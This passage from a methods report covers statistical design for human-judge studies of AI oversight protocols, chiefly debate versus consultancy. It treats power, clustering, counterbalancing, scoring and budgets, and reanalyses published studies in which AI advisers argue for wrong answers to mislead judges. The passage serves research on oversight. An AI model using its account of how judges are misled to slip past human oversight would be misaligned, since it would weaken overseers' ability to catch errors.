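3. Assign ten questions to each judge, exactly as the real study would.
4. For each judgment, add the arm's accuracy, the judge's skill and the question's departure to get a probability of answering correctly. A judge with a skill of +8 facing a question with a departure of −10 in the debate arm has a probability of 70 + 8 − 10 = 68%.
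5. Draw a right or wrong answer with that probability.
6. Fit the planned mixed-effects model to the artificial data and record whether the effect of the protocol is significant.
7. Repeat the whole procedure at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the estimated power.

The simulation has to cut off probabilities at 0% and 100%, or it can work in log-odds, where the problem doesn't arise. The procedure has no separate step for the residual, because drawing a right or wrong answer creates it. With accuracy near 60% and the other two standard deviations as given, that draw has a standard deviation of about 45 points, the value used in the table (own arithmetic).

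The formula predicts about 67% power for this design, so a simulated figure far from that probably means the code has a mistake. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimate near 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points (own arithmetic). Running the same program with both accuracies set to 60% shows how often the planned analysis gives a false positive. If that rate is far above 5%, the analysis needs changing before anyone recruits a judge. For standard designs, Judd and colleagues also offer a web application that calculates power from the numbers of participants and stimuli and the assumed variances.

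The assumed standard deviations are the weak point, and researchers should take them from earlier data where they can. In a study of facial attractiveness cited by Judd and colleagues, 31 people rated 60 faces. Differences between faces accounted for 26% of the variance, compared with 15% for differences between raters. A pilot with five judges gives only a rough idea of how much judges differ, so it is safer to repeat the power calculation with several values. For the design with 40 judges per arm and ten questions, the smallest detectable effect would be 17 points if σ_question were 10 points instead of 15, and 27 points if it were 20. For the design with 200 questions, it stays between 11 and 12 points either way, so a team that is unsure how much its questions vary can protect itself by using many of them (own arithmetic).

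### COVID-19 claims judged after a debate or a consultancy

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 121 claims about COVID-19 that researchers had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Judges decided whether each claim was true, with advice from copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks do not work.

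Besides its 448 debates, the study has 448 consultancies, an average of 6.6 for each of 68 judges. Judges were right 60.0% of the time after a consultancy and 70.1% after a debate, a difference the paper reports as significant at p < 0.01. The gap was 15.2 points among mainstream judges but 4.7 points among sceptics, where it was not significant. Much of the difference came from mainstream judges giving up a right answer they had started with, which happened in 22.9% of their consultancies and 8.6% of their debates.

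The paper does not name the test behind the 10-point result. A test that treats all sessions as independent gives p = 0.002 and a confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points (own arithmetic). The researchers fitted mixed-effects logistic models to study the effect of prior beliefs. These models include a random effect for each participant but no term for the claim, although each claim received an average of 3.7 judgments per arm.

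The omission probably does not overturn the main result. With the standard deviations from the worked example, the standard error rises from 3.2 to about 4.0 points and the interval widens to between 2 and 18. The gain would stop being significant only if the 448 sessions per arm were equivalent to fewer than about 171 independent judgments. These are my own calculations. They treat the judges in the two arms as different people, which overstates the noise because the same people judged in both arms. They also assume that the claims were evenly spread, which understates the noise because the researchers matched claims to the survey questions that each judge had answered.

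The difference between mainstream and sceptical judges is much less certain. The model that compares the two groups gives an odds ratio of 1.55 for the extra benefit to mainstream judges, with an interval from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13). The paper's claim that debate helps mainstream judges most is therefore based on one significant result and one non-significant one. Adding a term for claims would most likely widen the interval.

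The assignment of judges is a bigger problem than the clustering. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The judges in the debate arm were therefore selected and had more practice, and no random-effects term can separate these advantages from the effect of debate. Before any AI advice, accuracy was similar in the two arms, at 63.2% for debate and 61.4% for consultancy. So the selected judges knew little more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at questioning an adviser and weighing what it said.

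### Law students reviewing default judgments

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built and tested an assistant that indicates whether a case file meets each legal requirement for a default judgment and cites the passages it relies on. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who has not responded to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt-collection cases each year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen requirements.

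The study randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases drawn from a set of 168, with a limit of ten minutes per case. The paper reports 204 evaluations in each branch, so at 12 cases per student, each accuracy figure is probably based on 17 reviewers. It does not explain how that number fits with the 66 students.

Accuracy, averaged over seven requirements per case, was 5.3 points higher with the assistant (p = 0.0001). The students also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. The largest gain in accuracy, from 78% to 88%, was on the date of the last payment, which determines whether the creditor sued in time and which a reviewer has to search for in the file.

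The analysis accounts for clustering by case. It compares paired reviews of the same case, so a difficult case affects both branches, and it averages the seven requirements into one figure instead of counting them as seven observations. But it treats the 204 pairs as independent, and the paper mentions no adjustment for reviewers, each of whom contributed a dozen pairs.

The published p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points and an interval of about 3 to 8. If the reviewers' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error would rise to about 2.1 and the interval would widen to about 1 to 10. The result would lose significance if the standard deviation were above roughly 7 points, which is large but possible for trained people who average about 88% without help. The time saving is more robust. It would lose significance only if reviewers' average times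 had a standard deviation of at least about 18 seconds, compared with an unassisted mean of 49 seconds (own arithmetic).

The sample is smaller than it looks for testing whether students catch bad cases, because only 11 of the 204 evaluations involved a defect serious enough to rule out a judgment. Unassisted students caught 73% of these and assisted students 82%, which is 8 and 9 evaluations (own arithmetic). The overall gain of 5.3 points came largely from students rejecting fewer valid files. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of defects limits what they can conclude about catching them. A study of whether oversight catches errors should measure its sample size by the number of questions that contain an error, since adding valid files would not strengthen that part of the comparison.

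### Screening and training judges

Researchers can also reduce judge noise by choosing judges who resemble one another. If screening halved σ_judge from 10 points to 5, the design with ten judges per arm and 40 questions could detect a gain of about 14 points instead of 18. Without screening, matching that would take 40 judges per arm making the same total number of judgments. In the design with 40 judges per arm and ten questions, the same screening would reduce the minimum detectable effect only from about 22 points to 21, because nearly all of that design's noise comes from the questions (own arithmetic).

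Judd and colleagues point out that results from a homogeneous group may not hold for people outside it. The COVID-19 study began with 650 survey respondents. The researchers shortlisted 158 for clear and consistent answers and demographic balance, kept 68 after checking how long they took and how thoroughly they responded, and chose 51 for the debates. The debate figure of 70.1% therefore comes from about one in 13 of the original respondents. Khan and colleagues also screened their judges, as did Parrish and colleagues in their two-turn study.

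Screening also determines the mix of people a study averages over. The COVID-19 study deliberately recruited equal numbers of mainstream and sceptical judges. Taken at face value, its gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics imply that a population with four mainstream judges for every sceptic would gain about 13 points instead of 10 (own arithmetic). Applying the result to a particular workforce therefore requires the figures for each group, with their intervals.

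Screening before random assignment narrows the population but keeps the comparison fair, because the same filter applies to both arms. Screening one arm further, as the COVID-19 study did, biases the comparison. Removing poor sessions afterwards can also bias it if one protocol produces more of them. The COVID-19 researchers discarded incomplete and abnormally short sessions, and a judge who finds a lone consultant tedious may rush more often than one following an argument. Reporting how many sessions each arm lost would let readers check for this bias.

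Training reduces differences between judges without excluding anyone, but it changes what the study measures. The law students had 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney, practised on acceptable and defective cases, and worked from a printed guide and a checklist. The unassisted students became stricter than the court, which had granted all 92 requests in a random sample even though six had defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment. This stronger baseline leaves less room for an assistant to improve decisions, so the study may understate how much the tool would help hurried staff. But court staff often have months of experience with such cases, and they may use the recommendations differently from beginners.

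Whether narrowing the population of judges is a fault depends on who will do the judging in practice. A company that plans to hire and train specialist raters should test its oversight method on people selected and trained in the same way. If it plans to rely on ordinary users who rate answers as they go, the method has to work despite the noise that screening would remove, so the study should recruit enough unscreened judges to average that noise out.

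## Within-subject designs, baseline measures and graded answers

Screening and training make judges more alike, while a within-subject design has every judge work in every arm and compares each judge's results under one protocol with their results under another. A judge who would be right 75% of the time under either protocol contributes equally to both averages, so their skill does not affect the measured difference between the protocols.

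Researchers can also reduce noise more easily by recording what a judge believed before the protocol began, or by asking for a probability instead of a choice between two answers. Either change can alter the question the study answers.

### How many judges the design saves

Suppose each judge has one score per arm, such as the percentage of 20 questions answered correctly, and scores have a standard deviation of σ in each arm. In a between-subject study with N_B judges split equally between two arms, the difference between the two average scores has variance 4σ²/N_B.

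In a within-subject study, each judge supplies a difference between two scores. Its variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between a judge's scores in the two arms. The correlation is high if the judges who do well in one arm also do well in the other. Averaging over N_W judges gives a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N_W. The two designs are equally precise when

N_W = N_B × (1 − ρ) / 2

In *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, Lakens (2016) takes this formula from a textbook and illustrates it with simulated IQ scores that have a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation of the differences was 21 with no correlation, 11 with a correlation of 0.7 and 2 with one of 0.99. Even with no correlation, 64 people can replace 128, because each provides two scores.

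The formula gives the number of people, but each person now does twice the judging. The total amount of judging is therefore N_B × (1 − ρ), compared with N_B in the between-subject study. At a correlation of zero, the design halves recruitment but does not reduce the total judging.

An oversight study can also use a within-subject design to gain precision while keeping each judge's workload constant. In the earlier example, ten judges per arm each answered all 40 questions, and the minimum detectable effect was 18 points. If the same 20 judges each answered 20 questions after a debate and the other 20 after a consultancy, the study would still collect 400 judgments per arm. Differences in skill between judges would no longer add noise to the comparison, so the minimum detectable effect would fall to about 13 points, and the power to detect a ten-point gain would rise from 34% to about 58%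 (own arithmetic).

That assumes debate helps every judge equally. If the gain varied between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, the minimum detectable effect would be about 14 points (own arithmetic). The mixed-effects model must also allow for this variation, so the term `(1 | judge)` becomes `(protocol | judge)`.

### Correlations in the single-turn debate study

Parrish and colleagues rotated workers through all three arms and reported how strongly workers' accuracy in one arm correlated with their accuracy in another. The table applies the formula to these correlations, for a comparison that would need 200 judges in a between-subject design. Apart from the correlations, the figures are this report's own calculations.

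| Arms compared | Correlation | Judges needed within-subject | Reduction in total judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story alone, and story with quotes | 0.30 | 70 | 30% |
| Story alone, and story with quotes and arguments | 0.43 | 57 | 43% |
| Story with quotes, and story with quotes and arguments | 0.15 | 85 | 15% |

The last row matters most for debate because it isolates the effect of the arguments, but it has the smallest saving. A team planning from that row should not rely heavily on its correlation of 0.15. If the correlation came from the 102 workers who did at least ten tasks in every arm, its 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.33 (own arithmetic).

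All three correlations look low for people doing nearly the same task three times. One reason is that each score is noisy. A worker whose true accuracy is 70% will, by chance, get five or fewer of ten questions right about 15% of the time. These chance errors are unrelated between arms, so they pull the correlation towards zero even if each worker's skill is the same in both.

If true accuracies average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each worker is equally skilled in both arms, scores in the two arms should correlate at about 0.05 with one question per arm, 0.33 with ten, 0.56 with 25 and 0.71 with 50 (own arithmetic). The reported correlations are therefore compatible with stable differences in skill, but they may also reflect real differences in how workers responded to the arguments, which some used and others ignored.

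A low correlation caused by noise is still the right one to use in the formula if the new study gives each judge as many questions as the old one did. If the old study asked ten questions per arm and the new one will ask 50, the team should expect a higher correlation and therefore a larger reduction in sample size.

### Learning, fatigue and suspicion

Judges' performance changes as they work through several arms. In the single-turn study, workers who did at least 50 tasks in an arm were about 4 points more accurate in their last ten tasks than in their first ten, and most of the improvement came after the first 20 tasks. They saw the correct answer after each judgment, so they could learn from it. If everyone had worked with quotes first and arguments second, practice would have made the arguments look more useful than they were.

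Fatigue has the opposite effect and lowers performance in whichever arm comes last. Sessions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* took about 11 minutes each, so a judge who did the average number of both consultancies and debates would have spent nearly three hours on them (own arithmetic). If every judge finishes one protocol before starting the other, a study cannot separate the effect of the protocol from those of practice and fatigue.

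Suspicion can also carry over from one arm to another. Parrish and colleagues suggested that workers who were fooled by a convincing false argument might second-guess their intuitions and rely only on text from the story. In a study with both consultancy and debate, a judge whom a consultant has just deceived may distrust both debaters in the next debate, even the honest one. A judge who starts with debates may learn to demand quotations and then question consultants more effectively than an inexperienced judge.

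Memory is the easiest hazard to prevent. Nobody should judge the same question twice, because the second answer would also draw on the first adviser's arguments. Parrish and colleagues followed this rule. In experiments that hide a story from the judge, each judge should also get only one question per story, because quotations from one debate can reveal the answer to another question about the same story.

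### Counterbalancing and its limits

Counterbalancing corrects for learning and fatigue by varying the order of the arms between judges, so that each arm comes early and late equally often. If judges are 4 points more accurate in the second half of the study and half of them do the debates first, both arms gain an average of 2 points, and the difference between them is unaffected.

The questions need the same treatment, because each judge can see each one only once. A study of debate and consultancy can divide its stories into two sets, A and B, and assign judges at random to four groups:

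| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debate on set A | Consultancy on set B |
| 2 | Consultancy on set A | Debate on set B |
| 3 | Debate on set B | Consultancy on set A |
| 4 | Consultancy on set B | Debate on set A |

Each set then appears under both protocols and in both halves, so a difficult set cannot favour either protocol. With more arms, there are more orders to balance. *ComplLLM* (2026) tested how signals from a language model affect people's judgments of conversations. Its 232 participants each judged seven conversations in each of four conditions. The order of conditions was drawn from all 24 possible orders, with about ten people per order. Five arms would have 120 possible orders. Few studies have enough participants to fill them all, so researchers would have to pick a subset in which every arm appears equally often in every position.

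Counterbalancing cancels carry-over only if both orders produce the same amount of it on average. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) showed that an estimate which pools both halves of a two-condition experiment is off by half the difference in average carry-over between the two orders. Suppose that debate truly raises judges' accuracy by 10 points over consultancy, that a consultancy makes judges more suspicious and so lowers their accuracy in later debates by 6 points, and that debates have no effect on later consultancies. The first half of the study would show a gain of 10 points and the second half a gain of 4, so the pooled estimate would be 7 (own arithmetic).

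Liu and Zhang advise against testing for unequal carry-over and pooling the halves only if the test finds none, because that test has less power than the test of the treatment effect that uses the first half alone. They demonstrated this with a survey in which people rated spending on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor" on a three-point scale. They subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of people who had seen "welfare" first, and the test still did not detect carry-over. That change would shrink the pooled effect of the wording from 0.28 points to about 0.18 (own arithmetic).

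The test for carry-over is very weak at the sample sizes of oversight experiments. If a judge's scores in the two arms have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the carry-over difference is about 3.5 times that of the pooled gain. A study just large enough to detect a ten-point gain could therefore reliably detect only carry-over differences of about 35 points or more. A difference of 35 points would bias the estimated gain by about 17 points (own arithmetic).

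Liu and Zhang nevertheless endorse within-subject designs. They ask researchers to explain why carry-over should be about equal in the two orders, and to report how large a difference in carry-over would overturn the conclusion. If judges were randomly assigned to orders, the first half is also a valid between-subject experiment, which a team can use if it doubts the pooled result. However, using only the first half reduces precision. In the welfare survey, the standard error was 0.033 with both answers and 0.070 with the first alone, so matching the precision of both answers would take about 4.6 times as many respondents (own arithmetic).

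Evidence from survey research suggests that the bias is usually small. In six experiments, *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found no significant difference between effects measured with repeated questions and with single questions. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) ran a larger check with 13,163 people, each in six experiments. Repeated measurement consistently made effects slightly smaller, but the paper still recommended it in most cases because the gain in precision outweighed the bias.

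These experiments studied political opinions, and no adviser tried to mislead the participants. Being deceived by a consultant for ten minutes probably affects how people do the next task more than answering a question about foreign aid does.

### The case for one debate per judge

Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by showing each participant a single debate or consultancy, which they said prevents "cross-debate contamination effects". Contamination was a particular risk because they wrote the questions so that a person's general belief about a topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, would influence their answers to all the specific questions about it. Before any debate, general and specific beliefs agreed about 67% of the time. A judge who learned from one debate that such aircraft had carried passengers would have had an advantage on the next question about them.

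The decision added little judging. With one question per arm, accuracy near 50% and a standard deviation in skill of 10 percentage points, a judge's two answers would have a correlation of only about 0.04. If a between-subject comparison needs 770 people making one judgment each, the within-subject version would need about 370 people making two each, which is less than half the recruitment but 96% of the judging (own arithmetic). Within-subject designs save much judging only when each judge answers many questions, which also gives judges more time to learn, tire or become suspicious.

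### The judge's first answer as a baseline

Researchers can also compare each judge's answers before and after the protocol in a single session, using the first answer as a baseline. Carro and colleagues analysed such pairs with McNemar's test, which counts only the judges who switched answers.

The sample size depends on how many judges switch. If s is the share who switch and d is the gain in accuracy, a study with 80% power needs

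judges = 7.85 × (s − d²) / d²

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 25% of judges switched answers after a debate and 42.5% after a consultancy. Detecting a ten-point gain would take about 188 judges at the lower rate and about 326 at the higher (own arithmetic). The higher rate needs more judges because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the gain but still add noise.

The ordinary test assumes that judges switch answers independently, so Carro and colleagues replaced it for judges who had discussed the question together. They computed the net change in correct answers within each discussion room, then randomly flipped the sign of each room's change many times to see how large a total could arise by chance. The same method would work in a study where each judge answers several questions, with the signs flipped by judge instead of by room.

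If McNemar's test on judges' baseline and final answers replaces a comparison between arms, the study measures whether judges improved, which could happen simply because they had longer to think. A developer choosing between debate and consultancy needs to know which leaves judges more accurate, so it is better to compare the arms and adjust for the baseline.

Adjusting for first answers means comparing judges in different arms who gave the same first answer. This removes the variation in final answers that first answers predict, so the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between first and final answers within an arm. In the study by Carro and colleagues, r was about 0.54 for debate, 0.15 for consultancy and 0.36 for the two together. At r = 0.36, a study planned for 385 judges per arm could use about 336 instead (own arithmetic).

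The variance of the change from first to final answer is 2(1 − r) times that of the final answer alone, where r is the correlation between the two answers. Subtracting the first answer therefore improves precision only if r is above 0.5, as Data Colada also points out. With r at 0.36, subtracting would raise the requirement from 385 judges per arm to about 495 (own arithmetic). A first answer to an unfamiliar question is partly a guess, and subtracting it adds the noise of the guess to the result.

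Adjustment leaves the question unchanged, but collecting the baseline may not. Jordan and colleagues list three concerns about asking people twice:

- The first question may draw attention to particular considerations.
- People may try to stay consistent with their first answer.
- They may guess what the study is about and respond accordingly.

The pressure to stay consistent matters most in oversight experiments, which test whether people abandon wrong answers. Judges who have just committed to an answer may defend it against a debater who could otherwise have persuaded them. If raters in practice would never record a first answer, the study tests the protocol on judges who are harder to persuade than those raters. A team could check this by not asking a random half of the judges for a first answer, though it would then have no baseline for them.

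An extra question may also reduce the number of participants. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the promised gains in precision rest on the assumption that the design does not affect the sample size. The 13% saving in the example above would disappear if the longer procedure caused 13% of the judges to drop out.

### Probabilities instead of right or wrong

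When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a judge who puts 51% on the correct answer gets the same score as one who puts 99% on it. Recording the probability preserves this difference, and the extra information can reduce the number of judgments a study needs.

Suppose that the probabilities judges give to the correct answer follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that judges choose whichever answer they consider more likely. An accuracy of 60% then corresponds to an average probability of about 55%, and 70% to about 60.5%. The gain is smaller on the probability scale, about 5.4 points instead of 10, but the probabilities also vary much less than right-or-wrong answers do. Detecting the gain therefore takes about 214 judgments per arm with probabilities and 353 with accuracy, or about 39% fewer (own arithmetic). This saving disappears if judges nearly always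 report complete certainty, because nearly all their probabilities are then 0% or 100% and add almost nothing to the right-or-wrong answers.

The scale has to measure belief in the correct answer. Carro and colleagues asked for confidence from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, "extremely confident". On such a scale, 0 means that the judge is guessing, not that they are sure of the other answer. Confidence can also rise without judgment improving. In their study, it rose by 16 points after consultancy, although accuracy fell slightly, and by 10 points after debate, where accuracy improved. Using raw confidence as the outcome would have wrongly ranked consultancy above debate.

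*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* dealt with this by counting confidence as positive when the answer was right and negative when it was wrong. Among judges sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, the accuracy advantage of debate over consultancy was not significant (p = 0.2), but these judges moved towards the truth in 60.2% of debates and 50.2% of consultancies, a significant difference (p = 0.03). The p-value of 0.03 matches a test that treats every session as independent (own arithmetic), so accounting for clustering would weaken the evidence. The two results also measure different things, because a sceptic who becomes less sure of a wrong answer has moved towards the truth but is still scored as inaccurate.

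Recchia and colleagues stated a separate hypothesis for each of these questions. They predicted that talking to the model would raise the probability participants gave to the correct answer, that it would raise their accuracy, and that this accuracy would exceed the model's. A participant whose probability for the correct answer rises from 55% to 90% supports the first prediction but not the second. Comparing participants with the model requires right-or-wrong scoring, because the model's result was the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

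The better outcome measure depends on how a developer would use the judgments. If the developer trains a model only on which answer the judge picked, accuracy is appropriate, because greater certainty among judges who were already right would not change the training signal. If the developer trains on the judge's probability, accuracy misses part of the protocol's benefit.

Researchers who collect probabilities also have to choose how to score them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the COVID-19 study, judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they did worse than if they had always answered 50%.

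Michael and colleagues rewarded their judges with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the average probability or the Brier score does. Leaving aside the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who puts 1% on the correct answer loses about as many points as 21 judges combined who each put 80% on it (own arithmetic). In a small study, a few overconfident judgments could therefore determine which arm scores higher. Researchers can pay judges by the logarithmic score and still compare the arms on one of the other two measures, which limit how much a single judgment can affect the result.

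## What each judgment costs and how to spend a fixed budget

Within-subject designs and graded answers reduce the number of judgments a team has to pay for. The price per judgment varies widely between published experiments. Parrish and colleagues paid crowdworkers less than 50 cents per judgment, while Worledge and colleagues spent about $16 on each case review that entered their analysis.

### Published pay per judgment

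In the single-turn study, judges earned $0.15 per question, plus $0.40 if they were right. At the 70.6% accuracy of judges who saw quotes and arguments, that averages about $0.43 per question. The researchers kept the base pay low to discourage guessing, but a worker who clicked at random would still have averaged $0.35 per question for a few seconds' work (own arithmetic). The study therefore relied on catch trials, questions with an obvious answer that made up about a tenth of the tasks. The 6.2% of workers who got fewer than 60% of these right lost access to the study.

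Recchia and colleagues paid each participant £18.16 to answer four questions. Participants typically spent 18 minutes on a tutorial, 29 minutes on the questions and 18 minutes on follow-up tests of numeracy and reasoning. Dividing the payment in proportion to time gives a cost of about £2.03 per question, plus about £10 per participant regardless of the number of questions (own arithmetic).

The law students who reviewed default judgments each received a $100 gift card and dinner for a four-hour session. The gift card comes to $8.33 for each of their 12 cases. At 12 cases each, 66 students would have produced 792 reviews, but the analysis covers 408, so the gift cards cost about $16.18 per analysed review (own arithmetic).

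Khan and colleagues reported that judges spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each. Only 953 of those judgments belong to the final test. The rest came from training and from five weeks in which the team revised its protocols. Including that earlier work, the study used more than an hour of paid time for each judgment in the final test (own arithmetic).

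The last column of the table gives the cost of 770 judgments, enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% if all judgments are independent. I calculated all the entries except the published figures in the second column.

| Study | Published figure | Judging alone | With overheads | 770 judgments with overheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | $0.15, plus $0.40 if correct | $0.43 | $1.01 | $780 |
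| Recchia and colleagues | £18.16 for four questions | £2.03 | £4.54 | £3,500 |
| Worledge and colleagues | $100 for 12 cases | at most $4.17 | $16.18 | $12,500 |
| Khan and colleagues | over 1,000 hours for 6,476 judgments | 9 minutes | over an hour | over 800 hours |

None of these figures includes platform fees or the researchers' own time.

### Recruitment, arguments and answer keys

The single-turn study shows how much recruiting judges can add to a budget. Parrish and colleagues paid 400 people $2 each to take a reading test, plus $1 to each of the 249 who passed, and 194 of those later worked as judges. Recruitment therefore cost about $5.40 per working judge. A separate group of pilot judges had to pass a longer test and then a trial of the task. Finding 55 of them cost at least $20 per judge (own arithmetic).

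Writing the arguments was more expensive. Each writer received $18 per story plus a bonus, which averaged $7.43 and was larger when judges believed an argument for a wrong answer. For the published part of the dataset, the writers' pay was about $5,700, the same as the pay for all 13,248 judgments. The team also paid 24 applicants $36 each for a tutorial and a trial assignment. Including the pay for writers and applicants and the cost of recruitment raises the cost per judgment from $0.43 to about $1.01 (own arithmetic).

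Language models can now write the arguments cheaply, but somebody still has to establish the correct answers. In the default-judgment study, three research assistants independently checked each of 188 cases, and each assistant took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. The total is about 133 hours, roughly the most time the 66 students could have spent reviewing cases under the ten-minute limit (own arithmetic). Researchers who use a public dataset such as QuALITY avoid this work because its answers have already been checked.

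Higher pay does not necessarily buy better judgments. Recchia and colleagues told half of their participants that they could earn a £6 bonus for questioning the model in a way that another model could imitate to answer more accurately. The bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, but with about 384 judgments in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more (own arithmetic), so a smaller benefit remains possible.

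### More judges or more judgments from each

A team with a fixed budget can recruit many judges for a few questions each or a few judges for many questions. A judgment from a new judge reduces noise more than another from an existing judge, but each new judge costs money to recruit and train.

Let F be the fixed cost of a judge, c the cost of one judgment and m the number of judgments per judge. As before, σ_judge is the standard deviation of skill and σ_residual the random variation in a single judgment. In a between-subject design, the part of the variance that depends on m is proportional to σ²_judge + σ²_residual/m, divided by the number of judges. The number of judges that the budget allows is proportional to 1/(F + cm). For a given budget, the variance is therefore proportional to

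(σ²_judge + σ²_residual/m) × (F + cm)

Multiplying this out gives two terms that do not depend on m and two that do, σ²_judge × cm and σ²_residual × F/m. The first of these grows with m and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Solving for m gives

best number of judgments per judge = (σ_residual / σ_judge) × √(F / c)

I derived this result and the figures that follow. The best number of questions per judge rises when judges are expensive to recruit and falls when they differ a lot in skill. It does not depend on the budget, so a team with twice the money should recruit twice as many judges and give each the same number of questions.

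Using Recchia and colleagues' costs, F is about £10.06 and c about £2.03. If the standard deviation is 10 points for skill and 45 for the residual, the best number of questions per judge is 4.5 × √4.97, or about ten. The table shows what £5,000 would buy in a two-arm study with 200 questions, if the question term has a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Judgments per judge | Judges per arm | Judgments per arm | Minimum detectable effect |
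|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 206 | 13.4 points |
| 4 | 137 | 548 | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 82 | 820 | 8.7 points |
| 20 | 49 | 980 | 9.1 points |
| 40 | 27 | 1,080 | 10.3 points |

With 40 questions per judge, the team collects almost twice as many judgments as with four, but the minimum detectable effect is larger because the judgments come from only 27 people per arm. The minimum detectable effect changes little near the best number of questions, and five per judge would give about the same result as 20, so the team doesn't need a precise estimate of σ_judge. If σ_judge were 5 points instead of 10, the best number would be 20 questions, and a team that had chosen ten would lose little power.

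The rule doesn't account for fatigue. At seven minutes per question, ten questions plus the tutorial and follow-up tests would take over an hour and three quarters, and 40 would take most of a working day. Dropping the follow-up tests would halve the fixed cost, and the best number of questions would fall to about seven.

In a within-subject design, the variation between judges that matters is σ_gain, the standard deviation of the protocol's benefit across judges. The best number of questions per judge, across both arms, is 2 × (σ_residual / σ_gain) × √(F / c). With Recchia and colleagues' costs and a σ_gain of 10 points, this is about 20 questions, ten in each arm. Workers in the single-turn study averaged 68 judgments across three arms. For a two-arm version at that study's prices, the formula gives 32 judgments per worker if σ_gain is 10 points and 64 if it is 5.

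If preparing one question for both arms costs q, the best number of judgments per question in each arm is (σ_residual / σ_question) × √(q / 2c). Researchers can use the two rules separately because the number of judges and the number of questions affect different terms of the variance.

In the single-turn study, two human-written arguments cost about $3.82, so the formula gives about six judgments per question in each arm. If a model wrote both arguments for 5 cents and the answer were already known, the formula would give less than one, so it would be better to use a new question for every judgment in an arm until the questions run out. For the legal cases, where checking the answers took 42 minutes per case, the formula gives about four judgments per question, assuming research assistants and students cost the same per hour.

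### Language models as judges

A language model can judge thousands of debates for less than a small human study costs. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used models in place of human judges to cut costs and test protocol changes faster. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and made about 5 million model calls.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It was also better than having the judge answer without help when the judge could not see the source text, but it made little or no difference on most other tasks. The researchers suspected that judging a debate was unfamiliar to the models, whose training had favoured answering questions directly. They suggested studies with human judges for comparison.

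The number of model calls is a poor guide to the precision of each comparison. With 128 questions per task and accuracies near 70%, two protocols would have to differ by about 16 points for the comparison to detect the difference reliably, if the analysis ignored that both protocols used the same questions (own arithmetic). Accounting for the shared questions would lower that figure, but repeated calls cannot replace new questions.

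Khan and colleagues tested human and model judges on the same kinds of debate:

| Protocol | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Human and model judges ranked the protocols in the same order, but debate's advantage over consultancy was 10 points with human judges and 22 with models. A team that expected a 22-point advantage would plan for about 70 judgments per arm. If its judges were people with the observed accuracies, the study would have about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference (own arithmetic).

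More recent experiments show that even the direction of the effect can depend on the choice of model. Carro and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate after a debate, but more than 75,000 decisions from models gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). The fall is not significant on its own, but the two changes differ by about 12 points, with a p-value of roughly 0.007 if the published values come from ordinary two-sided tests on separate data (own arithmetic).

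These models also began with accuracies near 85%, while the human judges began near 50%. When a judge already knows most of the answers, a debate has less room to raise the judge's accuracy and more room to lower it. A model that is weaker than the debaters may therefore still be a poor substitute for a person who has never studied the subject.

Weighting votes by confidence raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the group procedures significantly improved the accuracy of model judges, even with larger panels. This may be because models make similar mistakes, so another copy adds little information.

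In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the benefit of debate depended on which models were paired. One model proposed an answer, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models. It had no detectable effect for two other pairs.

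Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The paper treats this as a hypothesis, because five pairs are too few to establish it. A study of only one pair could have found either a large benefit or none.

Model judges are still useful for deciding what to test on people. The same paper found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough. If that also held for people, each judgment would take less reading time and a fixed budget would buy more of them. This could be tested in a small human experiment before the main study.

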